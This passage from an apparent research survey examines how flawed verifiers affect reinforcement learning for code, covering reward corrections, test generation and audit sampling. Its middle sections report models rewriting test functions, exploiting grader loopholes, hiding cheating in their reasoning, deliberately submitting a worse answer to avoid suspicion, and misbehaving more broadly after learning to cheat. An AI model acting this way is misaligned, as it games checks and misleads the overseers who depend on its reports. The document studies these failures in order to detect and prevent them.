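The rule is only rough. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses, slightly less than OLMo's initial success rate of 16.2%, yet training still favored it over correct answers. One likely reason is that the model behind the rule treats each problem separately, but a single trick works on every problem, while getting one sum right helps only a little with the next.

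This also explains how a verifier with a low initial error rate can ruin a training run. The initial rate reflects how often the untrained policy produces answers the verifier misjudges, and training can change that. With the rule that accepts near misses, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Egashira and colleagues also halved the accepted range, so that the verifier accepted near misses only above the true answer, or only below it. The initial error rate fell, but the trained models did worse, probably because the policy learned to overshoot or undershoot every time.

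An exploit also has to be rewarded often enough for the policy to learn it. When responses containing "python" earned the undeserved reward only 80% of the time, learning was very slow but did not fully collapse. One run got worse for about 100 steps and then recovered. At 50%, the policy did not learn to use the trigger. A policy that gets 20% of its sums right can earn more reward from a trick that works half the time, but a policy that gets 90% right cannot.

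### Occasional access to a perfect verifier

A developer may be able to use a much better verifier for a small part of training. Egashira and colleagues tested this by switching between the faulty verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required the perfect verifier on every second step.

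In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so the steps that used it provided no training signal, and all the learning came from the steps with the perfect verifier. The faulty verifier's false-positive rate still climbed to 100%, so a developer who looked only at that rate would have wrongly concluded that the remedy had failed.

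It is uncertain how much of this applies to code. A model can easily add a word to the text around a sum, but a wrong program has to pass real tests when it runs. No study has calculated the conditional advantage of the false positives in an actual test suite. Slow programs like the nested-loop one seem the most likely errors to spread by habit.

### Coding models that learn to beat the tests

The clearest examples in code come from experiments where researchers deliberately left a loophole open. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained small models with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems and let them overwrite the function that ran the tests, though they never suggested this in the prompt. They then measured how often each model cheated on new problems when it could, and how many problems it solved when it could not.

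| Model | Cheating rate | LeetCode pass@1 | Same, if trained without the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 99.9% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 11.5% | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 14.0% | not reported |

Phi-4-mini lost over nine tenths of its LeetCode score after training with the loophole, but its score on the easier HumanEval benchmark fell only from 68.2% to 57.3%. Part of the LeetCode loss may therefore have come from the model no longer trying to solve hard problems of this kind, because it had learned that it didn't need to.

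Phi-4-mini and Llama each went through the same three phases in all five of their runs. During about the first ten steps, they often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the rewritten versions. Then they mostly went back to solving the problems. After about step 25, they started rewriting the tests again, this time successfully, and cheating became the dominant behavior.

Wu and Tang used the middle phase to test what brings cheating back. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini found enough correct solutions that it never returned to cheating, but Llama, which solved fewer, still did. They also limited how many correct rollouts could count toward each update, trying limits from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Both models went back to rewriting the tests sooner when the limit was lower. This agrees with the rough rule above that training favors an exploit when it is more common than honest success.

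In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used a larger model and harder-to-find loopholes. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on about 3,200 CodeContests problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed from an incomplete set, and the software that ran those tests had three weaknesses. The prompt contained only the problem. They measured true performance with a complete set of tests that was not used in training.

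The true pass rate rose to 49% over about the first 100 steps, with no sign of trouble. It then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the training tests kept rising, to 86%. Sustained cheating, which the researchers define as at least a quarter of rollouts passing the training tests while failing almost all of the complete tests, began around step 164. By the end of the run, about 65% of rollouts did this.

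The model's written reasoning about solutions that cheated also changed. It described them as correct in 82% of cases at step 40 and 14% at step 200, while the share of cases in which it stated that the output was wrong rose from 11% to 74%. Early on, the policy seems to have found rewarded outputs by chance and treated them as real solutions.

Beigi and colleagues next took copies of the model from step 180, when about 40% of its rollouts cheated, and trained them further under different rewards. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model switched to the remaining one and exploited it in 49% to 61% of rollouts within 60 steps. Switching to the complete tests cut cheating to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. But when they brought the flawed tests back after 80 steps, the model returned to sustained cheating in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time, so the accurate rewards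 had not removed what it had learned.

Telling the model not to cheat helps only partly. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports on four models, including a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coder and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, that trained on code with a prompt describing three weaknesses of the grader. Some prompts asked the model to exploit these weaknesses and others forbade it. All four models learned to cheat. Forbidding it delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it, and models told not to cheat often disguised what they were doing in their reasoning.

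Policies can also inherit cheating from a teacher's data, and in *Countdown-Code* a contaminated share of about 1% was enough.

### What laboratories report about their own models

Developers of the largest models see related behavior, but most of their published figures come from evaluations rather than training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI cautions there that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable.

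When the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for any public model in that test setup.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, as Højmark and colleagues summarize it, reports that the model internally distinguished coding environments that were easy to cheat from those that were not, and that this distinction grew sharper over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell, so some of that reward depended on keeping track of the grader. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the card, reports hidden awareness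 of grading in about 24% of training episodes in the coding environments most open to cheating, and active exploitation of it in 6%. The comparable figure for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 was around 5% of all sampled episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

In another case, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

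Laboratories also measure cheating by giving models coding problems that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of these problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. Earlier Claude models had higher rates in both cases. These rates overstate how often a model would cheat in ordinary work, where an honest attempt can succeed, but they may be realistic for training sets with faulty tests that no correct program can pass.

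### Does learned cheating spread to other behavior?

An exploitable verifier may harm a model's behavior outside programming as well as its code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models in coding environments where they could cheat. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated settings. They pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals.

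Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with a public model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 LiveCodeBench problems and changed the tests so that correct programs would fail, then trained the model with GRPO for 24 steps, using prompts that hinted at the loopholes. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost 100% of the time by the end. It also became more willing to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and to frame a colleague for a violation. In the runs where it never learned to cheat, its willingness to do these things didn't change. Each condition had five runs, which makes this firmer evidence than most results in the field.

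Anthropic's most effective remedy was to change the training prompt. When the prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but did not misbehave more widely. Jose and Stastny found the same, but Golechha and colleagues (2026), in another replication, found no measurable benefit on the models they tested, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating on tests as helpful to developers. The model then spoke more favorably of cheating, but after reinforcement learning it misbehaved more than it did without the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their misbehavior scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other cheating runs.

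The rewards in these experiments were equally undeserved with and without the permissive prompt, so the wider misbehavior seems to depend on how the model interprets what it is doing. Ordinary false positives, such as accepting an honest attempt that misses a special case, are therefore less likely to have the same effect. Zhang makes this point about the MBPP errors but did not test it.

### Growing attention to the grader

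A policy that predicts what its grader will reward can find the grader's errors much faster than one that finds them by chance. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how this tendency developed during one capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

Normally a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave alike, since the grader usually rewards what the developers intend. To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on invented documents. One copy read that the grader prefers a certain coding style, such as double quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. If *R* is how often a copy uses the style, the measure is

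$$\Delta = \mathrm{logit}\,R_{\text{grader prefers it}} - \mathrm{logit}\,R_{\text{leadership prefers it}}$$

where logit *R* is the logarithm of *R*/(1 − *R*). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

They repeated this for three styles, four checkpoints and several pairs of authorities, and averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, whether the documents set it against the users, the leadership or European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little across checkpoints, so the later checkpoints had not simply become better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

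Another test used honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish a coding task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. On the scale above, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.75 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one.

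This result comes from a single training run and does not show that verifier errors caused the change. Paying attention to the grader is a good strategy under any verifier, including a perfect one. More accurate tests would leave a model that does this with fewer errors to exploit, but would not necessarily stop it from looking for them. Learning to exploit errors does seem to strengthen the tendency to pay attention to the grader. Redwood Research trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat, and its average shift toward the grader's preference on one style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

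### What decides whether exploitation happens

The experiments differ in how easily the policy could reach the error and how often honest work paid.

| Study | Model size | What earned undeserved reward | Honest success | When it took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jose and Stastny | 70B | Loopholes hinted at in the prompt | None possible | Within 24 steps |
| Wu and Tang | 3B and 4B | Rewriting the tests | Rare | After about 25 steps |
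| Egashira and colleagues (arithmetic) | 1.7B and 7B | Near misses | 16% to 21% at first | About 50 steps |
| Beigi and colleagues | 14B | Undisclosed loopholes | Up to 49% | About 164 steps |
| Zhang | 1B to 1.5B | Ordinary wrong programs | A third to a half | No growth in 400 to 800 steps |

Whether the model's own outputs trigger the error seems to matter most. An instruction-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model never wrote the word "python" in the arithmetic task, so a verifier that ruined two other models did not harm it. In code, a loophole in the grading software works on every problem once the model has found it. The mistakes in the MBPP runs were varied, so no single trick worked on every problem.

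Model size matters mainly because larger models can find more obscure weaknesses in the verifier. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the cheating rate at the end of training was 8% for a 1.5B model, 48% for a 7B model and 65% for a 14B model. But almost any model can exploit an obvious weakness, and the 3B and 4B models that could rewrite their tests cheated more than the 14B model did. Previous training also matters. Gupta and Joshi note that the two models that cheated after seeing contaminated teacher data were both Qwen models, while a Llama model of similar size resisted.

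Longer runs give a policy more time to find an error, but the time required varies widely. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted eight biases in a language model judge. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Step counts are also hard to compare across experiments because the number of rollouts per step differs. Wu and Tang's models were trained on 6,400 rollouts in their first 25 steps, as many as one of Zhang's MBPP runs used in all 400. The MBPP result therefore doesn't rule out exploitation in runs of the size that laboratories use.

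Models exploit the verifier sooner when they get little reward from correct solutions, as Wu and Tang showed directly by limiting correct rollouts. Exploitation can still begin when correct solutions bring plenty of reward. The 14B model was solving about half its problems when it started using loopholes, but it still got little reward on the other half, where the loopholes also worked.

A test with a wrong expected output rejects every correct solution, so the policy can earn a reward on that problem only by exploiting a loophole. This gives developers a reason to care about false negatives that the two error rates don't capture. Jose and Stastny built their whole training set from such tests. A dataset with thousands of them, like the original CodeContests, might push a policy toward exploits it would not otherwise have used, but no one has tested this on naturally faulty tests.

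Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The arithmetic experiments support this strongly, because they compare both kinds of error on the same task with the same models. The evidence in code is more indirect. The MBPP suite gave about 7% of its rewards to wrong programs and did little measurable harm, while the 14B model lost most of its ability through a few loopholes that it apparently never used before training. But those experiments also differ in model, task and length, and every severe case involved a weakness that researchers had planted or left open. The error rate still determines how much learning slows down when the policy can't control the errors. When it can, the rate measured before training is a poor guide, because the policy will change it.

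## How can verifiers be improved and their errors caught?

Most of the harmful errors described so far come from a missing test, a wrong test or a loophole in the grading software. Developers can write better tests, use another model as a judge, or adjust the training algorithm to allow for errors. Whichever they choose, they still have to check which programs earn rewards.

### How HardTests builds a suite

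A contest site's own judge would be the best verifier, but submitting every rollout to it would take far too long. He and colleagues instead have GPT-4o prepare substitute tests, mostly by writing small programs that generate inputs:

1. GPT-4o writes ten inputs itself, imitating the samples in the problem statement. These are short and mainly check the basic logic.
2. It writes a function that returns a random input within the problem's limits, and the software runs this function 20 times. This produces the long inputs that a language model cannot type out reliably.
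3. If the answer can only be one of a few values, such as "yes" or "no", GPT-4o replaces the random generator with one generator for each value, and each runs ten times. Otherwise nearly every random input might have the answer "no", and a program that always prints "no" would pass.
4. It describes several flawed solutions, such as a brute-force search, and the situations in which each would fail or run out of time. It writes a generator for each situation, which again runs ten times.
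5. It writes a validator, a function that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules, and the software discards the inputs that do not.
6. Up to eight human-written solutions run on the remaining inputs. If two of them give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, the outputs they agree on become the expected answers.

He et al. measured what each type of input contributes by scoring the suite with some types left out. Each cell below gives precision, then recall, averaged over the four difficulty levels.

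| Who wrote the programs | Direct inputs only | With random or per-answer inputs | With inputs aimed at flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.4% / 92.3% | 64.7% / 92.0% | 79.2% / 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53.1% / 97.2% | 73.2% / 96.1% | 81.5% / 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% / 97.7% | 91.2% / 96.9% | 93.2% / 96.5% |
| Human programmers | 62.7% / 94.2% | 76.8% / 93.2% | 79.1% / 93.0% |

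For the 7B model, precision nearly doubles while recall stays near 92%. More tests usually mean more faulty tests, so the small loss of recall suggests that the validator and the agreement between solutions work well. But the ablation varies only the inputs, so it does not measure those two steps.

The inputs aimed at flawed solutions help most when the programs come from weak models. They reduce the share of accepted programs that are wrong by about two fifths for the 7B model, a quarter for GPT-4o and a tenth for human programmers. A developer training a stronger policy would therefore probably gain less from this step than the 7B results suggest.

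The tests cost an average of $0.23 per problem in GPT-4o fees, or about $6,000 for the 26,600 problems in the dataset. Correct solutions are harder to obtain. Only 68% of the problems that He and colleagues collected came with one, and they dropped the rest. Two solutions can also share a mistake and give the same wrong answer. Newly invented problems have no archive of accepted solutions, and He and colleagues mostly leave creating tests without known solutions to future work. Rajan's successful repairs of repository-level tests also needed a known solution, the developers' own patch.

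### Tests that evolve against programs

Another approach is to collect programs that models have written and look for tests that some of them pass and others fail. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied this approach in *EvolveCoder* to problems from five public collections. GPT-4.1-mini first rewrote each problem as a harder one and wrote about 20 tests for it, including the expected outputs. The original solutions may not solve the rewritten problem, so there was no trusted program that could produce those outputs.

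For each problem, eight open models then wrote eight solutions each, 64 in total. In each of three rounds, a language model received five of these programs with their test results and wrote new tests. These were meant either to make the best-scoring programs fail or to distinguish between programs whose results had been nearly identical so far.

Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the tests from each round. The average covers five scores on coding benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench.

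| Tests used for training | Tests per problem | Average score | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | | 44.8 | 54.2 |
| Initial tests | 10.8 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| After round 1 | 20.9 | 47.2 | 57.2 |
| After round 2 | 28.4 | 48.5 | 59.6 |
| After round 3 | 35.0 | 49.0 | 59.7 |

The added tests account for 2.4 of the 4.2 points gained. The average rose with every round, and if the four test suites were equally good, the chance of that order would be 1 in 24. But the paper reports no repeated runs, and the number of problems also grew by 15% between the initial tests and the last round, so the added tests may not explain all of the improvement.

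The accuracy of the tests is also unclear. The share of candidate programs that pass fell from 43.8% to 31.2% over the rounds, which could mean that the new tests catch more wrong programs, reject more correct ones, or both. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that a lower pass rate does not prove the tests are better, and they report neither precision nor recall.

They guard against wrong tests mainly by deleting any test that fewer than 10% of the programs pass. With 64 programs, a test needs at least seven passes to be kept. Suppose that five of the programs are correct and the other 59 share a subtle fault. A test that exposes the fault gets only five passes, so the filter deletes it, even though it is the most useful test for that problem. If ten programs make the same mistake, a test whose expected output repeats that mistake would be kept, and every correct program would fail it. Such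 a test resembles the wrong answer keys that Zhu and Kang found so damaging in mathematics.

In *ACE* (2026), one model alternates between writing solutions and writing inputs meant to break them, and the results help decide which solutions to fine-tune the model on. The method has no known correct outputs for these inputs, so it drops any test that every candidate solution fails. Those tests mostly had invalid inputs, but the rule would also drop a valid test that exposes a mistake all the candidates share.

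*Code-A1* (2026) changes the tests throughout training because a fixed suite cannot adapt as the policy improves. It trains one model to write code and another to write tests, and it rewards the test writer more when the code fails. If one model did both jobs and could see the code, it could write easy tests for itself. Using separate models removes that incentive, but the test writer can also be rewarded for tests with wrong expected outputs, since these make correct code fail, so the method needs some other check on the tests.

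### Judging code without running it

A language model can also read a program and decide whether it is correct. This requires no tests, so it is useful for programming languages and projects where it is hard to set up an environment to run the code.

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained judges with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each judge is given a contest problem and two to five programs, and has to pick the only program that passes every test. They trained the judges with GRPO on easy comparisons between programs from weaker models, in which the wrong programs pass at most half of the tests, and then tested the judges on problems outside the training data. Random guessing would score about 32%.

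| Comparison | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| Programs from stronger models | 46.1% | 67.3% | 83.7% |
| Wrong programs pass 70% to 90% of the tests | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |
| Edits meant to mislead the judge | 41.0% | 65.0% | 83.7% |

The 14B judge handles programs from stronger models well, which would matter if a small judge had to supervise a larger policy. It does much worse when the wrong programs are nearly right. It also needs a lot of reasoning, and cutting its limit from 16,384 tokens to 4,096 lowers its average over the four rows from 80.5% to 62.7%.

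Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not use the judges to train a coding model, because doing so for every variant would have cost too much. The comparison task is easier than giving rewards in at least one respect, since the judge knows that exactly one program is correct, whereas a group of rollouts may contain no correct programs or several. The task also leaves out the hardest cases. With about 25 tests per problem, a program that fails only one test passes 96% of them, which is above the 90% limit for wrong programs, but such programs are the most likely to pass a weaker test suite.

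The risk is clearer in experiments that used judges as rewards. Plesner and colleagues tried two judges, and both trained a worse policy than the real MBPP tests did. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Higher accuracy did not always help much, though. The model xVerify checks mathematical answers far more accurately than a common rule-based checker, but it improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

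Policies can also learn to fool a judge. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as an answer. In another, researchers retrained a judge to resist such strings, and the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42. A new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Venkatkrishna and colleagues warn that a policy might exploit their judges too. It may be safer to limit a judge's role, as in TinyV, where the judge rechecks only the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected.

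A small model can also write tests that other software runs. In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to do this. The training penalized the model if its test crashed or contradicted a known correct program, and a passing test earned more reward the more of the program's branches it covered. At first the model mostly wrote tests for ordinary cases, so the team increased the reward for reaching the last few branches.

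One way to choose the best of several candidate programs is to count how many tests each one passes. A wrong test then lowers a correct program's count by only one. In the usual training setup, a program must pass every test to earn the reward, so the same wrong test would leave the correct program with none. Tests that work well for choosing programs may therefore be too unreliable for reinforcement learning.

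### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier errs, the training algorithm can adjust for it. With *F* and *N* again as the false-positive and false-negative rates, El Mansouri and colleagues replace the observed reward *r* with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - F}{1 - F - N}$$

For the earlier example suite, with *F* at 15% and *N* at 10%, a pass becomes a reward of about 1.13 and a failure becomes −0.2. A correct program passes 90% of the time and a wrong one 15% of the time, so their average rewards are exactly 1 and 0, the same as a perfect verifier would give.

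This substitution has no effect in standard GRPO, because subtracting the group mean cancels the shift and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either skip the division or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors.

When they skip it, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/*J*, or 1.33 for the example suite. They also use one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, so the correction gives rewards more weight relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. It does not identify which verdicts are wrong. Random errors only weaken the average signal. The correction restores the signal's strength but amplifies the random variation by the same factor.

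With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, the correction recovered part of the loss in most cases:

| Model and task | No errors | With errors | With errors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, grade-school mathematics | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, grade-school mathematics | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% |

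The Llama model scored 5.4 points higher when trained with errors and a correction for them than when trained without errors. Removing the effect of the errors cannot explain that, so some of the gain must come from something else, such as the larger updates. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, which helps a model generalize.

The paper's code experiment used RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model that scores a program without running it. The model accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23% of correct ones, so its *J* was only 0.24. On APPS problems, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 9.0% to 10.5% and Llama-3.2-1B from 8.6% to 8.7%. These gains are small enough to be due to chance, and the paper does not show that they persist over repeated runs.

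The developer also has to estimate the error rates. To do this, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions and created wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by adding bugs to working programs. For the mathematics reward models, their theory allows an error of 18% to 23% in the estimate of *J*. The larger problem for code is that artificial bugs may be easier or harder to detect than the policy's own mistakes, and testing with more artificial bugs would not fix this.

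*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the Cai of *CodeContests-O*) proposes a similar correction and a second that needs only the false-negative rate, *N*. A simple weighting shows how the second is possible. Each accepted program gets a weight of *N* and each rejected one a weight of −(1 − *N*). If *N* is 10%, these weights are 0.1 and −0.9. Correct programs are accepted 90% of the time, so their average weight is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, while wrong programs average −*J*. Training pushes wrong programs down and leaves correct ones alone, so correct programs become relatively more likely. The false-positive rate affects only how strongly wrong programs are pushed down.

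Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers, which keeps the estimate current as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of rejections is enough, and that with real verifiers the gain over the uncorrected checker was 1.2 to 2.8 points. Those experiments were all in mathematics.

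Both teams assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Zhu and Kang used data that breaks this assumption, with wrong answers written by the model itself, to test the correction that uses only the false-negative rate. Even when given the true error rates, the correction did no better than ordinary GRPO. On the database task with natural errors, models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on clean data. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, did significantly worse with the correction than without it.

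This is probably because a correction based on the average *J* strengthens the signal on every problem, including those with a wrong answer key, where the signal pushes the policy toward wrong answers. In code, correcting for an overall error rate can't fix a test with a wrong expected output. Gupta and Joshi also found that nobody has tested either team's correction against false positives that a policy can learn to exploit. As the policy learned to exploit them, the false-positive rate would rise, and an estimate made before training would soon be wrong.

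### How many programs to check

A developer can learn a lot about a verifier by taking a random sample of the programs it accepted and checking them properly. If a share *w* of all accepted programs is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no wrong program is (1 − *w*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *w*, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-w)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

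For *n* = 59 this gives 4.95%, so if all 59 audited programs are correct, the share of wrong ones is below about 5% with 95% confidence. Zhu and Kang found no errors in 100 of their labeling model's judgments and used the same reasoning to put its error rate below 3%. To show that the share of wrong programs is below 1%, a developer would need to audit 299 programs and find none wrong. The 5% limit requires a sample of 93 programs if one is wrong and 124 if two are.

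Even the small audit would catch many real problems. In Zhang's runs, the original MBPP tests gave about 7% of their rewards to wrong programs, and a sample of 59 rewarded programs would include at least one wrong program about 99% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the developer draws the programs independently from all the rewards in question. Auditing every accepted program from a few problems would violate this assumption, because rollouts on the same problem tend to share mistakes. If 59 programs came from six problems, and each problem's programs were either all right or all wrong, finding no errors would only show that the error share is below 39%.

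Audits need a separate sample of accepted programs from hard problems, because most accepted programs come from easier ones. An overall audit could find a low error rate even if most rewards on hard problems go to wrong programs.

Checking accepted programs doesn't find correct programs that the tests reject, so the developer also has to sample rejected programs. The false-negative rate is harder to estimate precisely this way, because most rejected programs are incorrect. The example suite accepted 18 correct programs and rejected 70 programs. If a sample of 59 rejected programs were all incorrect, up to 5% of the 70, or 3.5 programs, could still be correct. The false-negative rate could then be as high as 3.5 out of 21.5 correct programs, or 16%.

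Auditing a verifier requires a more accurate judge than the verifier itself. For contest problems, a developer can submit a few dozen programs to the original site, as He and colleagues did on a larger scale. For other problems, labeling can be difficult, as Zhang found, but developers can at least use a leakiness score like Zhang's to decide where to look first.

### Why an early audit goes out of date

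A developer needs to know both of the tests' error rates, not just their precision. Precision rises as a policy improves, even if the error rates stay the same. If the error rates also change, the two effects on precision can mask each other. The example suite had a precision of 60% when 20% of the programs were correct and the tests accepted 15% of the wrong ones. If half the programs are correct later but the tests accept 30% of the wrong ones, precision rises to 75% even though a wrong program is twice as likely to pass.

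The clearest evidence that error rates change comes from verifiers other than test suites. The one without reference answers, for example, became far more lenient as the model writing the answers got stronger. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study that rewarded answers for matching the policy's own majority answer. The accuracy of those rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. When a weak model judged medical answers against a list of criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that it had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training.

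The evidence for test suites is indirect. In the HardTests ablation, inputs aimed at flawed solutions caught many mistakes by a 7B model and fewer by GPT-4o or human programmers. If a policy's mistakes become more like a stronger model's as it improves, such inputs will catch fewer of them. But the ablation compared different models and people rather than following one policy over time. Zhang's MBPP runs did follow one policy, and the share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests hardly changed.

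Gupta and Joshi treat drift in test suites as a hypothesis, which is plausible for long runs on hard problems, especially if the policy can exploit an error. In the arithmetic experiments, near-miss errors became dominant within about 50 steps, so an audit done before training would have been useless by then.

Learned judges may be more vulnerable. As a policy improves, its wrong programs probably get closer to correct. The 14B *Aletheia* judge lost 21 points on such programs, but only about 4 points on programs that came from stronger models and were no closer to correct.

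Repeating the audit late in training catches only large changes, because a developer would have to check about 430 accepted programs each time to reliably detect an increase in the share of wrong programs from 5% to 10%. Running the current tests on a fixed, labeled set of programs takes much less work and shows whether a change comes from the tests or from the policy. It can also reveal accidental changes, such as a slower machine that makes correct programs time out.

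### What to measure and report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol in their October 2026 survey because most studies describe their verifiers too briefly for anyone to compare the results. The table lists the items that matter most for code and the reason for each.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The verifier's exact version and settings, and separately those of the final grader | Time limits and output checkers change verdicts |
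| Both error rates on the policy's own programs, at the start and end of training | Rates measured on other programs may not apply |
| Whether errors are random or follow a pattern | The policy can exploit a pattern |
| A trusted score beside the training reward | The reward can rise while the policy gets worse |
| Final and best checkpoints, with pass@1 and pass@k | Choosing the best checkpoint can flatter a run |
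| Several runs with different seeds | Two runs on the same tests give different models |
| More than one model family, and a run with random rewards | Some models improve even with meaningless rewards |
| Problems published after the model's training data ends | The model may have memorized older ones |
| The programs, verdicts and code | Other researchers can repeat the audit |

The trusted score is the most useful warning during a run. Its tests should come from a different source than the training tests, or they may miss the same errors. Checking a regular sample of rollouts is enough to show whether the two scores are moving apart. Even a few dozen programs would have revealed the gap in Beigi and colleagues' experiment. A developer can also use the trusted score as a reward, which helped in the arithmetic experiments, but then it is no longer independent.

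Smaller differences between test suites take more runs to detect. If runs are as noisy as Zhang's, reliably detecting a one-point difference takes about six runs per suite, and detecting a half-point difference takes about 18. Most of the comparisons described earlier used one run per suite.

Repeating a large training run six times is expensive, so few teams will do it with the biggest models. Saving each program with its verdict costs almost nothing by comparison, and it lets teams audit the verifier long after the run has ended. Zhang's study comes closest to the full protocol, which was affordable because the models were small and the exercises short.
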